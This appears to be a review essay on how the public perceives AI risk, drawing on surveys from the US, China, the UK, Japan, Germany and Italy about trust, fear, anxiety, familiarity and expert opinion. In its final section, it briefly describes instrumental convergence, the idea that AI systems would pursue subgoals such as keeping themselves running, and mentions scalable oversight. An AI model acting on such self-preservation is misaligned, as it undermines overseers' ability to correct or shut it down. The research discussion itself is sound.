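In 2023, people who supported slowing AI more strongly had, on average, less trust in governments, companies and AI systems. The single question about trust in governments correlates negatively with support for a slowdown, at -0.28. People who trust governments also tend to trust companies (0.68) and AI systems (0.62), and people who trust companies and AI systems more tend to support a slowdown less. Bullock and colleagues write that people with higher trust in government favor regulation, and their coefficients of 0.23 and 0.20 seem to support this. But more trust in governments goes with more support for slowing AI only among people with the same levels of trust in companies and AI systems, and the coefficient for the single question is then just 0.09.

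Many people still want AI to develop more slowly. In the February 2026 survey by Gottfried and colleagues, 63% of US adults said AI was advancing too quickly and 2% said too slowly. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a similar majority from September 2026.

### "Vigilant trust" in China

A large Chinese survey gives a less tidy result. *Beyond Risk Reduction* analyzes household interviews with people aged 18 to 70 across 31 provinces, which took place between October 2024 and February 2025. *Beyond Risk Reduction* (2026) reports 10,294 valid responses, though its main models use only the 6,617 people who did not answer "do not know" to key questions. The interviewers asked about trust in automated technology in general, not in companies, and distinguished four aspects of it:

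- a trusting stance, meaning a general readiness to rely on automated technology
- competence, the belief that the technology is capable
- benevolence, the belief that it is well-intentioned
- integrity, the belief that it follows accepted principles such as honesty and fairness

Eight questions measured perceived risks, such as lost jobs, privacy violations and biased algorithms, and six measured perceived benefits, such as convenience and efficiency. The table shows how each aspect of trust predicted the two ratings when the other aspects and AI literacy (how well people say they understand and use AI) were held fixed.

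| | Perceived benefits | Perceived risks |
|---|---|---|
| Trusting stance | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Competence | 0.13 | 0.02 (not significant) |
| Benevolence | 0.03 | -0.20 |
| Integrity | 0.16 | -0.02 (not significant) |
| AI literacy | 0.40 | 0.17 |

All four aspects of trust were associated with higher perceived benefits, but only benevolence was associated with lower perceived risk. A trusting stance was associated with slightly higher perceived risk. The researchers call this combination "vigilant trust". They suggest that people who are open to a technology pay more attention to it and so notice both its advantages and its dangers. This is plausible, but the survey did not measure attention. People who tend to agree with any statement an interviewer reads out would also score high on trust, benefits and risks.

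The finding about benevolence makes sense because a capable system can do more damage if someone misuses it. Believing in its competence therefore gives little reassurance without some belief in good intentions. In separate models for the AI products people had heard of most and least, belief in competence was associated with higher perceived risk, while belief in benevolence was still associated with lower risk. If the same holds in the United States, the doubts about motives that Eom and colleagues found there should matter more for perceived risk than doubts about reliability.

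In the AIMS survey, Americans who trusted AI systems saw less risk in them (-0.43), whereas in China three of the four aspects of trust correlated positively with perceived risk before controlling for other variables. A tendency to agree can't easily explain the difference, because both surveys used statements to agree or disagree with. The content of the risk questions might explain it, since it is easier to trust a chatbot while expecting it to take jobs than while expecting it to cause extinction. Politics may also contribute. The Chinese researchers suggest that people who feel protected by the state can acknowledge AI's risks without backing away from it. In a KPMG survey that Axios' *Americans distrust AI giants* (2023) cites, confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI was 86% in China and 49% in the United States. However, *Beyond Risk Reduction* reports no measure of trust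 in the government, so this explanation remains a guess.

Neither survey tests the second half of prediction 3, that trust matters most to people who know little, because neither compares the link between trust and perceived risk among people with more and less knowledge. The main Chinese analysis is poorly suited to this comparison anyway, because it excluded the 36% of the sample who answered "do not know", probably including many of the least knowledgeable. Pauer and colleagues' work on 33 other hazards, which contradicted the prediction, is still the better evidence on this question.

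### Does trust come first?

Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara (2026), in *Beyond the machine*, treat trust in AI as the outcome rather than a predictor. In November 2024 they surveyed 1,040 people in the UK and 2,195 in Japan, who rated how much they trusted AI from 1 to 7. The averages were 2.48 in the UK and 3.41 in Japan. The published coefficients are in raw units, and the table shows them standardized using the standard deviations in the paper. Each coefficient is adjusted for the other predictors, demographics, political views, willingness to take risks and confidence in knowing how AI can help.

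| Predictor of trust in AI | UK | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Optimism about AI | 0.39 | 0.18 |
| Agreement with "AI scares me" | -0.19 | -0.11 |
| Trust in government | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Trust in university scientists | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Trust in other people | 0.11 | 0.14 |

People who trusted governments, scientists and strangers also trusted AI more, which Pickering and colleagues see as trust in institutions extending to the technology. But in the UK, feelings about AI were the stronger predictors. Adding optimism to the British model reduced the coefficient for fear by about a third, so the two overlap. The optimism scale covers enthusiasm, benefits and comfort with AI, so it comes close to measuring whether people like AI.

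In Japan, workers who expected AI to replace their job trusted it slightly more, while in the UK there was no clear relation between the two. The researchers mention Japan's aging population and shortage of workers as a possible reason. People who expect AI to replace them may also have a high opinion of its competence.

In Pickering and colleagues' model, fear influences trust, while in the Chinese model, trust influences perceived risk. Both models fit their data reasonably well, and one-time surveys can't establish the causal order. Researchers studying older technologies debated the same problem in the early 2000s. Michael Siegrist's studies of gene technology supported a causal chain in which trust in the institutions in charge leads people to see more benefit and less risk, and therefore to accept the technology. In the rival account, a general attitude toward gene technology shapes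 all these judgments, so people who dislike it call it risky and useless and say its regulators can't be trusted.

If trust affects acceptance through perceived risk and benefit, controlling for those perceptions should remove most of the link between trust and acceptance. If a general attitude drives all of these judgments, controlling for that attitude should remove most of the link between trust and perceived risk. In 2005 Wouter Poortinga and Nick Pidgeon compared the two accounts using three British data sets on genetically modified food, and their results favored the second account. Trust in regulation seemed to reflect how acceptable people found the food more than it caused that acceptance.

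The AIMS data offer some support for both accounts. Trust in industry is no longer associated with support for bans once perceived risk is held constant, as Siegrist's account predicts. But holding support for a slowdown constant weakens the correlation between trust in industry and perceived risk from -0.39 to about -0.20, which suggests that a general attitude to AI partly underlies both. Support for a slowdown is only a rough measure of that attitude, so a better one might weaken the correlation further.

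A better test would use a change in trust that has nothing to do with AI, and American politics comes close to providing one. Democrats now distrust the government more than Republicans do, so if that distrust makes people see more risk in AI, Democrats should also see more risk. In October 2025, Eom and colleagues found almost no difference, with 48.7% of Democrats and 47.0% of Republicans choosing one of the top two levels of risk to society. But even if the whole AIMS correlation of -0.31 were causal, the 13-point party gap in distrust of the government in early 2026 would produce a gap of only four or five points in perceived risk, which a survey of this size could easily miss.

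Lennart Sjöberg, a Swedish psychologist, argued in 2001 that trust explains only a modest part of perceived risk, because people can believe that experts are honest and competent and still think there is a lot that science does not know. The AI surveys are fairly consistent with this. In the AIMS data, all three kinds of trust together account for about 20% of the variation in perceived risk, and in the Chinese data the four aspects of trust and AI literacy account for 9%. Sjöberg's reason also applies to AI, since someone may think that a company's safety researchers are excellent and honest and still worry about what a future system will do, because the researchers cannot be sure either.

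### When trust can stand in for knowledge

If trust does affect perceived risk, relying on it need not be a mistake. Very few people can test an AI model for dangerous abilities, and most of what the public hears about such tests comes from the company that built the model. Pickering and colleagues describe trust in developers and regulators as a shortcut for people who lack detailed knowledge of how a system works.

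Nora and Samir both think that 20 out of 100 new AI systems are dangerous. A developer then announces that its latest system has passed its safety tests. Nora trusts the developer and thinks it would announce a pass for 95% of its safe systems but only 10% of its dangerous ones. Out of 100 systems, she would expect it to announce a pass for 76 safe ones and 2 dangerous ones, so she puts the chance that this one is dangerous at 2 in 78, or about 3%. Samir thinks the developer would announce a pass for 95% of its systems whether they were safe or not. He would expect it to announce a pass for 76 safe ones and 19 dangerous ones, so his estimate stays at 19 in 95, or 20%.

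A person who trusts an AI developer and one who doesn't can reach different judgments of risk, each reasoning correctly from what they believe about the developer. A survey of people like them would find a correlation between trust and lower perceived risk, even if none of them had any feelings about AI. The correlation alone is no evidence that people are irrational.

Whether Nora's conclusion is correct depends on whether the developer deserves her trust. Her figure of 10% would be reasonable if outside evaluators checked the tests, or if the company had held back dangerous systems before, but not if she trusted the company only because she enjoys using its chatbot. Pickering and colleagues similarly warn that misplaced trust can increase harm where oversight is weak. The surveys measure how much people trust AI companies, but not their grounds for it.

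Trusting a developer should also raise perceived risk when the developer says that AI is dangerous. In May 2023, the month the AIMS survey began, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a public statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. The AIMS questions measure whether people think developers put safety first and can control what they build, but not whether people believe developers' warnings. That second kind of trust might well correlate positively with perceived risk.

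## Fear, dread and anxiety about AI

People can dislike AI without fearing it. An illustrator who finds AI pictures ugly and a patient who is terrified that an AI system will miss a tumor might both choose the most negative answer on a valence scale. Prediction 4, that fear and dread raise perceived risk, applies only to the patient, so testing it requires measures that distinguish fear from dislike.

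### How fear differs from dislike

Psychologists often explain emotions through appraisals, the judgments about a situation that produce a particular feeling. *The Threats of Artificial Intelligence Scale (TAI)* (Kieslich, Lünich and Marcinkowski, 2020) uses an account by Craig Smith and Richard Lazarus, in which people feel fear when they see an ambiguous danger to something they care about and doubt that they can cope with it. Anger is just as unpleasant, but angry people tend to feel certain about what has happened, to blame someone for it and to think that people could control the situation.

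These appraisals may influence judgments of risk. In the 2001 study that Lu, Efendić and Feldman later replicated, Jennifer Lerner and Dacher Keltner found that fearful people judged risks more pessimistically, while angry people judged them more optimistically, much as happy people did. Valence alone can't explain this difference, because fear and anger are both negative. Hope is positive but, like fear, it involves uncertainty, because people don't hope for something they are already sure of. Someone who is hopeful about AI might therefore see more risk in it than someone who is simply pleased with it.

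The prediction for anger at AI itself is less clear. Lerner and Keltner's theory mainly concerns emotions that carry over from something unrelated, whereas anger at AI often has a cause that is relevant to AI's risks. A writer who is angry that a company trained its model on her books has also learned something about how that company behaves. Her anger and her risk rating could both be high for that reason, even if an angry mood on its own would lower the rating. The main scales for emotional reactions to AI measure fear and anxiety but not anger, so researchers can't use them to test this.

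### Who is afraid of AI

One of the first measures of this fear came from Liang and Lee, who in 2017 published results from the Chapman Survey of American Fears. The 1,541 US adults who completed it in May 2015 came from a probability sample, meaning that the pollsters chose at random whom to invite. They rated how afraid they were of four things, from 1 (not afraid) to 4 (very afraid):

- robots that make their own decisions and act on them
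- robots that take over people's jobs
- artificial intelligence
- people who rely on AI to do work

Answers to the four questions correlated at 0.68 to 0.85, so Liang and Lee averaged them into one score. The mean was 1.93, just below "slightly afraid", and 26% of the sample fell into the two most fearful of four groups. Baylor University's *People Afraid of Robots* (2017) used a broader definition, which included fear of technology that people don't understand, and classed more than a third of participants in the same survey as "technophobes". The size of the fearful minority therefore depends a good deal on how researchers define it. AI was not a leading worry at the time. It came seventh of eight in a list of Americans' top technology fears that Schneier (2015) reposted in *Terrifying Technologies*, well below cyberterrorism and the tracking of personal information.

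The table shows how the fear score correlated with other answers.

| Compared with fear of robots and AI | r |
|---|---|
| Fear of drones | 0.36 |
| Fear of loneliness | 0.25 |
| Fear of unemployment | 0.23 |
| Education | -0.13 |
| Watching science fiction and fantasy | 0.06 |
| Age | 0.05 |

One of the four questions is about losing jobs to robots, so a correlation with fear of unemployment is no surprise. The correlation with loneliness is about as large, even though none of the questions is about loneliness. Some people probably report more fear of everything, either because they are more fearful or because they choose higher ratings on any fear scale.

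Kieslich and colleagues also object that the questions mix robots with AI, and AI in general with its effect on jobs. A bigger gap for prediction 4 is that Liang and Lee did not analyze any rating of how risky people think AI is, so their results show who is afraid but not whether fear is associated with perceived risk.

### Threat and fear as separate measures

Kieslich and colleagues argue that people usually fear what an AI system might do to them rather than the system itself. A loan applicant, for example, considers whether the system might refuse them, and becomes afraid if that seems likely and they see no way around it. The researchers therefore built a scale for perceived threat and measured fear separately.

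They tested it on 891 Germans between September 30 and October 14, 2019. The sample was not representative, since 82% had the highest German school certificate. They randomly assigned each participant to one of three areas: loans, hiring or medical treatment. Participants rated how threatening they found AI performing each of four functions in that area, from 1 (non-threatening) to 5 (very threatening). In medicine, for example, they rated AI that detects diseases, forecasts how diseases will develop, recommends a treatment or decides on one. Each function had three differently worded items, and the table gives their average.

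| What the AI does | Loans | Hiring | Medical treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognizes something | 3.09 | 3.17 | 1.92 |
| Predicts a development | 2.77 | 3.69 | 2.27 |
| Recommends an action | 3.10 | 3.24 | 2.35 |
| Decides on an action | 4.03 | 4.34 | 3.83 |

In all three areas, people found AI most threatening when it made decisions. In medicine, they rated AI that decides on a treatment about 1.5 points more threatening than AI that recommends one, a slightly larger difference than between any two areas for the same function. A doctor or patient can turn down a recommendation, so the difference fits the idea that a danger is more frightening when people can't control it. Kieslich and colleagues suggest the loss of human autonomy as the reason but did not test it.

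Participants also rated how afraid, frightened and anxious the use of AI in their area made them feel. Threat predicted fear with a β of roughly 0.13 to 0.20, which Kieslich and colleagues call a small effect. This understates the link, because each coefficient covers only one of the four functions, with the other three held fixed. In raw units, each coefficient is about 0.19, so a person who found all four functions one point more threatening would report about 0.74 points more fear on the five-point scale. The researchers describe the correlations among the four threat ratings as high. If those correlations were 0.5 and each β were 0.17, the four ratings together would correlate about 0.54 with fear.

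People who see more threat in AI feel noticeably more afraid of it. Kieslich and colleagues conclude that threat triggers fear, whereas prediction 4 says that fear raises perceived risk. Participants gave all their answers in a single sitting, so the data are compatible with both. The study also did not measure general dislike of AI. To show that fear matters apart from general dislike, researchers would have to measure both in the same people and check whether fear still predicts perceived risk among those who dislike AI equally.

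### Scales for AI anxiety

More recent questionnaires measure "AI anxiety", which covers a wider range of worries. *Artificial intelligence anxiety*, a review for psychiatrists, defines it as fear, anxiety and stress that stem from too little understanding of AI's effects and development, or too little control over them. This definition assumes the causes of the anxiety, which still need to be explained. An engineer who understands AI well and is frightened by what she knows would meet the definition only because she can't control AI.

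In *The social anatomy of AI anxiety*, Uğur and Dursun (2025) combined questions from several existing scales into a 63-item survey. Between July and October 2024, they gave it to 1,151 adults, who rated each item from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). A factor analysis grouped the items into nine dimensions.

| Dimension | What it covers |
|---|---|
| General AI anxiety | Unease about AI and its progress |
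| AI interaction anxiety | Discomfort when dealing directly with AI |
| Technoparanoia | Worry about surveillance, control or misuse |
| Cybernetic revolt fear | Fear that AI will act on its own or dominate people |
| Job replacement anxiety | Worry about losing work to AI |
| Sociotechnical blindness | A sense that society is overlooking AI's risks and biases |
| Technophobia | Fear or avoidance of new technology |
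| Technology self-efficacy | Confidence in one's ability to understand and use AI |
| AI learning orientation | Curiosity and openness about learning AI |

The last two are not anxieties, and two others are nearly opinions about risk. A person can believe that society is neglecting the dangers of AI, or that governments will misuse it for surveillance, without feeling anxious.

In Uğur and Dursun's study, sociotechnical blindness and technoparanoia were the strongest positive predictors of general AI anxiety with demographics held fixed, while self-efficacy and learning orientation predicted less of it. But Uğur and Dursun adapted their questions on both sociotechnical blindness and general AI anxiety from the same scale, by Yu-Yin Wang and Yi-Shun Wang. In the original scale, the sociotechnical blindness items include being afraid that an AI product may be misused, or may get out of control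 and malfunction. People who say they are afraid of AI malfunctioning will naturally also say that AI makes them uneasy. This overlap probably accounts for part of the result, which makes it weaker evidence that beliefs about risk make people anxious.

Differences between groups were small. Women and men differed by about 0.2 standard deviations on three of the dimensions, and age groups did not differ significantly. People who used AI scored 0.17 to 0.29 standard deviations higher than non-users on general AI anxiety, technoparanoia and sociotechnical blindness. The largest of these gaps corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.14, but all three fit poorly with prediction 5, that familiarity lowers perceived risk.

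Some researchers combine threat and anxiety in a single measure. *Perceived AI empowerment and threat*, a study of university students, uses a five-item measure of threat that draws on both Kieslich and colleagues' scale and Wang and Wang's. Agreeing with the item "I am concerned that using AI may lead to unforeseen negative consequences" expresses both a feeling and a judgment of risk. A measure like this can still predict how students use AI, but it can't show whether fear raises perceived risk, because it doesn't measure the two separately.

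### AI's place on the dread and unknown scales

The older hazard research offers another way to test prediction 4, by comparing AI with other dangers. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026) describes AI as typically high in novelty and low in perceived controllability, which should place it high on both unknown risk and dread.

Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2024) introduced the largest collection of such ratings, the Basel Risk Norms, in *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception*. It contains ratings of 1,004 sources of risk, including AI, for overall risk and for nine characteristics much like those in the 1978 study. The nine characteristics together explained 82% of the variation in perceived risk between sources.

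One dimension, however, accounted for most of the variation that the analysis captured, and it correlated 0.82 with perceived risk. It combined dread and deadliness with some of the ratings of how new and how poorly known a danger is, so the ratings did not divide neatly into dread and unknown risk. The second dimension explained only slightly more variation than the third, fourth or fifth. Dread and unfamiliarity are harder to separate across a thousand sources of risk than across thirty, so a high position on both may be less informative about AI than the classic two-dimensional map suggests.

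Hussain and colleagues also found that ratings of the words for these hazards accounted for 64.5% of the variation in perceived risk. The ratings covered emotions such as fear, anger and joy, as well as how common and how concrete each word is. Models trained on text and on people's free associations also picked up emotional aspects of risk that the nine characteristics missed.

In April 2025, Carbone, Marcatto and colleagues (2025) had 300 Italian workers, about half of them in IT, rate seven digital hazards for *Perceiving Digital Threats and Artificial Intelligence*. Most of the hazards, including malware, phishing and identity theft, scored high on dread and low on unknown risk. Only generative AI scored high on both. Even the groups who rated their cybersecurity expertise highest found it the least familiar hazard.

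Yet participants rated generative AI and internet browsing as the least risky of the seven hazards. They rated stolen passwords, identity theft and malware as the riskiest, though these evoked only moderate dread. Dread and novelty alone would have predicted a higher risk rating for AI.

The descriptions that participants read may explain this. They defined credential theft as criminals stealing passwords and bank details, which makes harm part of the definition, and generative AI as a technology that produces text, images and video, with ChatGPT as an example. A person may reasonably think that AI could do terrible things and still see more risk in a theft than in a chatbot. Describing criminals who use AI to impersonate a victim's relatives might well have changed the order.

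The correlations across people support prediction 4, and they are the better test of it. For all seven hazards, including generative AI, participants who gave higher dread ratings also saw more risk, while the correlations between unknown risk and perceived risk were generally weak. But Carbone and colleagues measured dread with five scales, and only one of them, from "common" to "terrifying", concerns a feeling. The others are closer to questions about the danger itself, such as whether the harm is uncontrollable or fatal and how many people it could reach.

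### Conservatism and high-stakes uses

In *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence*, Castelo and Ward (2021) proposed that conservatives see more risk in AI because they are more sensitive to threat, but only where failure would have serious consequences. They treated the seriousness of the consequences as the counterpart of dread.

In one study, 400 Americans recruited online rated the risk of relying on AI on a scale from 0 to 100. With age, gender, income and education held fixed, greater social conservatism predicted more perceived risk for driverless cars (β = 0.22) and medical diagnosis (0.14). The coefficient for AI in general was 0.08 and not statistically distinguishable from zero. In a later study with 502 people, conservatism predicted the perceived risk of AI that drives a car (0.27) but not of AI that recommends music (0.04).

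The contrast between cars and music fits the proposed explanation, but it could also arise because few people of any political view see much danger in the music. The average risk rating was 64 for the car and 21 for the music, so there was less disagreement about the music for conservatism to predict.

The weak result for AI in general is harder to reconcile with dread. Castelo and Ward suggest that "AI in general" brings harmless uses to mind, such as smart thermostats. But participants in that study had just read that AI might decide to manipulate or hurt humans. They also did not treat AI in general as harmless, since the predicted risk rating for the least conservative people was 62, not far below the 67 for medical diagnosis.

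Castelo and Ward also never asked participants how much dread they felt, so the explanation through dread rests on the kind of task involved. In another of their studies, they sorted 27 tasks by how consequential a separate group had rated them. Conservatism predicted lower trust in AI for the consequential tasks, but only weakly (β = -0.04).

The political pattern may also have been temporary, since Eom and colleagues found almost no gap between the parties in October 2025. This does not refute the earlier result, because party and social conservatism are different measures. But if a stable sensitivity to threat explained the pattern, the gap should be fairly stable too.

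### Emotion between risk and trust

The UK and Arab study in *Do emotions matter in AI?*, which linked perceived risk to trust through emotional response, had 316 participants from the UK and 323 from Arab Gulf states. They rated four scenarios that combined low or high automation with low or high criticality, meaning how much is at stake. The researchers then used mediation analysis, which splits the link between two measures into a part that runs through a third measure and a part that doesn't. With invented numbers, it works like this:

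1. Estimate how strongly perceived risk predicts trust. Suppose β is -0.50.
2. Estimate how strongly perceived risk predicts emotional response, with higher scores for more positive feelings. Suppose this β is -0.60.
3. Predict trust from perceived risk and emotional response together. Suppose the β is 0.50 for emotional response and -0.20 for perceived risk.
4. Multiply the result of step 2 by the coefficient for emotional response: -0.60 × 0.50 = -0.30. This is the indirect part, which runs through emotion. The direct part is the remaining -0.20, and the two add up to the original -0.50.

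Mediation is "partial" if the direct effect is still statistically distinguishable from zero, and "full" if it is not. In the UK sample, mediation was full in the scenario with low automation and low criticality. It was partial in the other three UK scenarios and in every scenario in the Arab sample.

The study found full mediation in the low-stakes scenario, but the associations there were also the weakest, which makes full mediation easier to obtain. The result therefore doesn't establish that Britons rely entirely on their feelings when little is at stake. If the total association in that scenario were only -0.20 and emotion accounted for 60% of it, as in the invented example, the direct part would be -0.08, too small to distinguish from zero with 316 people. The same 60% share would then count as full mediation in one scenario and partial mediation in another.

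Emotional response correlated negatively with perceived risk, so higher scores apparently mean more positive feelings, and the measure is closer to valence than to fear. The model also puts perceived risk before emotion, which reverses the order in prediction 4. The mediation analysis can't establish which order is right.

*The Mediating Effects of Emotions on Trust through Risk Perception* (2025) studies specific emotions in automated driving and compares cars that make errors with cars that don't. This has one advantage over a questionnaire about AI in the abstract, because drivers who become anxious after an error are reacting to something the car has done.

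## Familiarity, knowledge and expertise

A driver whose automated car makes an error knows the technology better afterwards and may well fear it more. If prediction 5 is right and familiarity lowers perceived risk, such cases should be exceptions. Whether they are depends on the kind of familiarity. Researchers have used "familiarity" to mean using AI, feeling knowledgeable about it, working on it professionally, and knowing the arguments that it is dangerous.

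People can have one kind of familiarity without the others. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026), for example, suggests that someone can be good at using generative AI and still be unaware of harmful practices in its development.

### People who use AI more

In the 2023 AIMS data, people with more exposure to AI saw slightly less risk in it (r = -0.11), but the two measures share only about 1% of their variation. To measure exposure, Bullock and colleagues averaged how often people encountered AI systems and how often they encountered news or stories about AI. Using a helpful chatbot and reading about AI scams would therefore both count as exposure, although they might affect perceived risk in opposite ways.

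Exposure to AI has a weak negative correlation with perceived risk (-0.11), but among people with equal trust in AI systems, the correlation is positive, at about +0.13. Exposure also correlates with trust at 0.49. Contact with AI may make people trust it more while also teaching them about its dangers. Alternatively, people who already trust AI may choose to use it, in which case the -0.11 would not show that using AI reassures people.

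The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) has newer figures from a survey of 1,320 US adults in June and July 2026. The table gives the percentage who expected AI to have a negative impact over the next ten years, with the percentage who expected a *very* negative impact in brackets. In the past month, non-users had not used AI, light users had used it a few times at most, and heavy users had used it many times or almost every day.

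| Negative impact on | Non-users | Light users | Heavy users |
|---|---|---|---|
| The US overall | 54% (34%) | 40% (21%) | 29% (13%) |
| Education and skills | 49% (34%) | 42% (26%) | 31% (17%) |
| Children's safety online | 66% (51%) | 63% (41%) | 55% (30%) |
| Employment and jobs | 58% (41%) | 59% (32%) | 57% (26%) |
| Privacy and data security | 68% (51%) | 69% (46%) | 69% (39%) |

Heavy users were much less pessimistic than non-users about AI's impact on the country and education. Nearly the same share of each group expected a negative impact on jobs and privacy, but heavy users less often expected a very negative one. Non-users were also more often unsure. Among people who gave an opinion on jobs, 67% of non-users and 60% of heavy users expected a negative impact.

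Using AI would plausibly change people's minds about education more than about privacy, because someone who learns Spanish with a chatbot can see whether it helps, but not what happens to their data. However, the gap between users and non-users is also wide for medical research, which hardly anyone can judge from using a chatbot. In February and March 2026, 72% of heavy users and 31% of non-users expected AI to have a positive impact on medical research. This difference seems to reflect people's general attitude to AI more than their experience with it.

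Some people also avoid AI because they see risks in it. When Gottfried and colleagues asked Americans who did not use chatbots why, six in ten gave lack of interest as a major reason, and concerns about privacy and accuracy came next. If worried people avoid chatbots, users would be less worried on average than non-users even if using a chatbot never reassured anyone.

A comparison of age groups shows the opposite pattern. In February 2026, 66% of adults under 30 used chatbots and 48% expected AI to be bad for society. Among people aged 65 and over, only 23% used chatbots and 35% expected this. A generation can therefore use AI widely without coming to like it. The comparison doesn't show that use makes people pessimistic, because young people differ from older people in many other ways, such as having most of their working lives ahead of them.

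### Does concern wear off?

New technologies often alarm people at first, so concern about AI might fade as people get used to it. Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025), in *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, tested this with national surveys of 1,555 US adults in February 2024 and 1,716 in February 2025. Participants rated AI science and scientists on 13 items, scored from 1 to 5, with higher scores for more favorable views. More Americans were using AI by the second survey, but overall opinions had not changed significantly. The item on unintended consequences scored lowest both times (2.26 and 2.33), and trustworthiness stayed at about 3.

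Scores did improve on one item, whether AI science benefits the respondent personally, where the average rose from 3.15 to 3.34. The increase is nearly four times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, even with 13 items. Americans may have found AI more useful without thinking any better of the scientists behind it. However, Walter and colleagues did not compare users with non-users, and their items measure opinions of the field and its scientists more than the perceived risk of AI.

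Concern also showed little sign of fading in 2026. Chatbot use among US adults rose to 49% in February 2026 from 33% two years earlier, according to Tech Newsday's *Americans are using AI chatbots more than ever, but most remain skeptical* (2026), though a change in the question's wording may explain part of the rise. The next table shows the percentage who felt more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, using figures from Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026).

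| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All US adults | 37% | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |
| Ages 18–29 | 31% | 29% | 42% | 39% | 47% | 55% |
| Ages 30–49 | 34% | 34% | 48% | 47% | 48% | 51% |
| Ages 50–64 | 41% | 43% | 59% | 56% | 52% | 47% |
| Ages 65 and over | 43% | 45% | 61% | 59% | 56% | 59% |

The overall figure has barely moved since 2023, but this is a weak test of whether using AI makes people less likely to expect harm. In the Annenberg data, light users were 14 points less likely than non-users to expect a negative impact on the country, and heavy users were 25 points less likely. Even if using AI caused the whole difference, the national figure would fall by only two to four points if another 16% of the population became users. Other influences could easily hide a drop that small.

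The results by age are more informative because concern moved in different directions. Among people aged 50 to 64, it fell by 12 points between 2023 and 2026, as would be expected if they were getting used to AI. Among adults under 30, who use chatbots most, it rose by 13 points. Using AI may still reassure some people, but it has not been enough to reassure young Americans.

Following the same people over time would be a better test. The Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed the same 1,241 people in early spring and summer 2026 and found no significant change in how many expected AI to have a negative impact on the country. But their reported use of AI did not rise over those four months either, so the result is little evidence about novelty. Their opposition to new data centers in their area grew by about 12 points, so opinions about AI can change quickly for reasons other than personal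 use.

### People who feel they know about AI

In the German survey, people with higher "AI readiness" perceived slightly less risk (r = -0.18). Brauner and colleagues measured AI readiness with part of a questionnaire for medical students, which covers how well people understand AI and how able they feel to use it. The relationship with perceived risk was β = -0.10 with age, gender and general technology readiness held fixed. AI readiness was more closely related to perceived benefit (r = 0.27, β = 0.19).

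Americans show a similar pattern. In the February 2026 survey by Gottfried and colleagues, 20% of people who had heard a lot about AI expected it to be good for society, compared with 13% of those who had heard a little. But the percentages who expected it to be bad were almost the same, at 39% and 41%.

In other studies, people who feel informed see more risk. In the Chinese household survey, for example, people with higher AI literacy saw more risk. In *Public perceptions of AI-driven decision-making in healthcare* (2026), people who were more familiar with different forms of AI rated automated health decisions as more helpful but also riskier, while AI literacy was not significantly related to perceived risk. Brauner and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Lee and colleagues in which people who knew more about ChatGPT tended to see AI as riskier.

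Some of this disagreement may come from differences in what the questions measure. A question about how able people feel to use AI partly measures confidence, and people who feel able to cope with something usually fear it less. A question about how much they have heard about AI also measures their exposure to bad news. Neither question measures how much people know, so it would be useful to add a quiz on how AI systems work and fail.

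### AI experts and the public

Professional expertise is a stricter criterion than feeling well informed. *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) compared 5,410 US adults with 1,013 AI experts in surveys from the summer and fall of 2024.

| | US adults | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 51% | 15% |
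| More excited than concerned | 11% | 47% |
| Think AI is more likely to harm than benefit them personally | 43% | 15% |
| *Extremely or very concerned about:* job losses | 56% | 25% |
| loss of human connection | 57% | 37% |
| people getting inaccurate information from AI | 66% | 70% |
| bias in AI decisions | 55% | 55% |
| Little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly | 59% | 55% |

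Experts were far less concerned than the public overall, but they worried just as much about inaccurate information and bias. If experts rated every danger lower simply because they liked AI more, they would probably have been less worried about these two as well. Inaccuracy and bias are well-documented failures of existing systems, so experts may worry most where they have seen AI fail. This is some evidence that knowledge affects perceived risk.

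Selection into the field could still explain much of the overall gap, since people who are excited about AI are more likely to make a career of it. Gender is one visible part of this selection. Men are less concerned about AI than women in both groups, and the published percentages imply that roughly 70% of the experts were men. If half had been women, the percentage of concerned experts would have been only about 18% instead of 15%, so gender explains little of the gap.

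Selection by attitude is harder to rule out. Brauner and colleagues describe a 2020 comparison by Crockett and colleagues, who found that computer science students and the general public differed clearly in their trust in AI and perceived risk. They read the result as a sign that education lowers perceived risk. But the students had chosen their subject, perhaps because they already liked technology. A study could separate the two explanations by measuring people's views before they began their training and following both those who stayed and those who left.

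Experts may also have a financial interest in thinking well of AI. McClain and colleagues found that 39% of experts at private companies lacked confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly, compared with 60% of experts at universities and 59% of the public. Expertise by itself therefore doesn't seem to make people trust AI companies. Experts in the two sectors had similar views of the government's ability to regulate AI, which makes it less likely that company staff are more trusting in general.

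Financial interest could explain the difference, but company staff may also know more about their employers' safety work or have joined companies they already trusted. Company pay also cannot explain why the academic experts in the German comparison saw less risk than the public. Academics can also have a stake in AI through grants and reputation, but neither study measured this.

### Knowing the arguments that AI is dangerous

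An AI expert may have spent years improving image recognition without reading anything about how AI could cause a catastrophe. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with graduate training, publications or work experience in machine learning, and asked how well they knew four ideas from AI safety research. One was instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same subgoals, such as keeping themselves running. Only 21% knew it well or fairly well, while 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name.

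Experts who knew the idea better were less likely to agree that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated (r = -0.23). Among experts who knew about scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems that are more capable than people), 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off" AI systems that behave badly, compared with 41% of the others. However, the most concerned experts knew slightly less about standard machine learning methods.

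Field suggests that some skepticism about AI risk comes from not knowing the research. But people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers, and some study them professionally. Average agreement that the risks are overstated was 1.57 out of 5 among the safety researchers in the sample, most from a single fellowship program, compared with 3.27 among academics and 3.57 among people in industry. The safety group probably had seven people, since every average reported for it is a multiple of one-seventh.

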